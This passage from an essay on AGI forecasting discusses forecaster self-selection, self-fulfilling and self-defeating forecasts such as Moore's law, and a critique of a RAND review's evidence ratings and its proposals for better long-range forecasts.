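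Forecasters are also self-selected. Superforecasters make up about 1.5% of a group who volunteered for forecasting tournaments, according to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that worry about AI leads some people to take up forecasting, which would raise the community's risk estimates. The XPT superforecasters' very low risk estimates suggest that this bias was weak among them, although it may be stronger on open platforms. On prediction markets with few traders, someone with a financial stake in AI could move a long-range price cheaply.

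### Forecasts that change the outcome

Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. Chip companies then used the trend to plan their research. In the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association built its technology roadmaps around it, so that suppliers, chipmakers and investors all worked to the same schedule. Sarma and colleagues recount that Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep pace with the trend.

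Moore's law, often cited as evidence that technological trends can be extrapolated for decades, was accurate partly because companies worked to make it true, which they could do only because physics allowed it. It is weaker evidence for trends that nobody has adopted as a target, or that run into a physical or scientific obstacle.

AGI forecasts could have a similar effect by attracting money and talented researchers. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2040 if everyone expected it then, and half a year sooner for each year earlier that people expected it. A widely believed forecast of 2030 would then bring AGI forward by five years to 2035, which is still five years later than forecast.

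A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues assumed in their 2027 forecast that nobody would substantially slow development, but in the same update they called on companies to do so. If companies agree and the milestone does not arrive, the forecast cannot be graded, because nobody will know whether the milestone would have arrived without the slowdown.

### RAND's assessment and proposals

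Sarma and colleagues' review is the broadest recent assessment of AGI forecasting. Language models drafted the text, the researchers checked and revised it, and the main survey figures are correct. But the review puts the effect of asking about the same milestone in a different way at 10 to 15 years, whereas the gap in 2023 was 17. It also repeats Armstrong and Sotala's claim about experts and non-experts without mentioning the spreadsheet error behind it.

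Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds of evidence by how consistent and independent they are, rather than by how well they predict AGI:

| Evidence | Rating |
|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | High |
| Investment in AI | High |
| Movement of forecasts toward earlier dates | High |
| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low |

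The low rating for specific dates is well supported. The high ratings for investment and for the movement of forecasts seem too generous. The review acknowledges that the boldest predictions often come from the companies investing the most, and the forecasts share many inputs.

Its most useful proposal is to pay independent teams to reproduce influential models, vary their assumptions and look for ways they could fail. This work now depends largely on volunteers. John Crox, for example, checked the inputs of Biological Anchors five years after Cotra's report. In 2020, a paid team might have questioned her figure for algorithmic progress.

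The review also recommends conditional forecasts. A government can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a policy would change that chance, so forecasters should estimate the chance with and without the policy. These estimates are more useful but, like LEAP's conditional forecasts, harder to grade. They also need a clear baseline. As another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed, scientists can calculate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making a usable product.

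The review suggests keeping benchmarks informative by refreshing their questions monthly, generating tasks at the time of the test and keeping some questions secret. These changes would reduce contamination, but analysts would have to put scores from each new set of questions on the same scale as earlier scores, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does for whole benchmarks.

Governments could also decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider their plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that long timelines need revising: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The first may not be far away, judging by METR's estimate of about one working week in November 2026. The review warns against automatic responses, however, because AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable without causing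 dramatic changes in policy.

Most of these proposals would take years to improve long-range forecasts. Sarma and colleagues accept that their research agenda would mostly come too late if AGI arrives very soon, but they consider it cheap enough to pursue anyway. The XPT has the same problem, since its next questions resolve three years after the date Lifland and colleagues give for a superhuman AI researcher.
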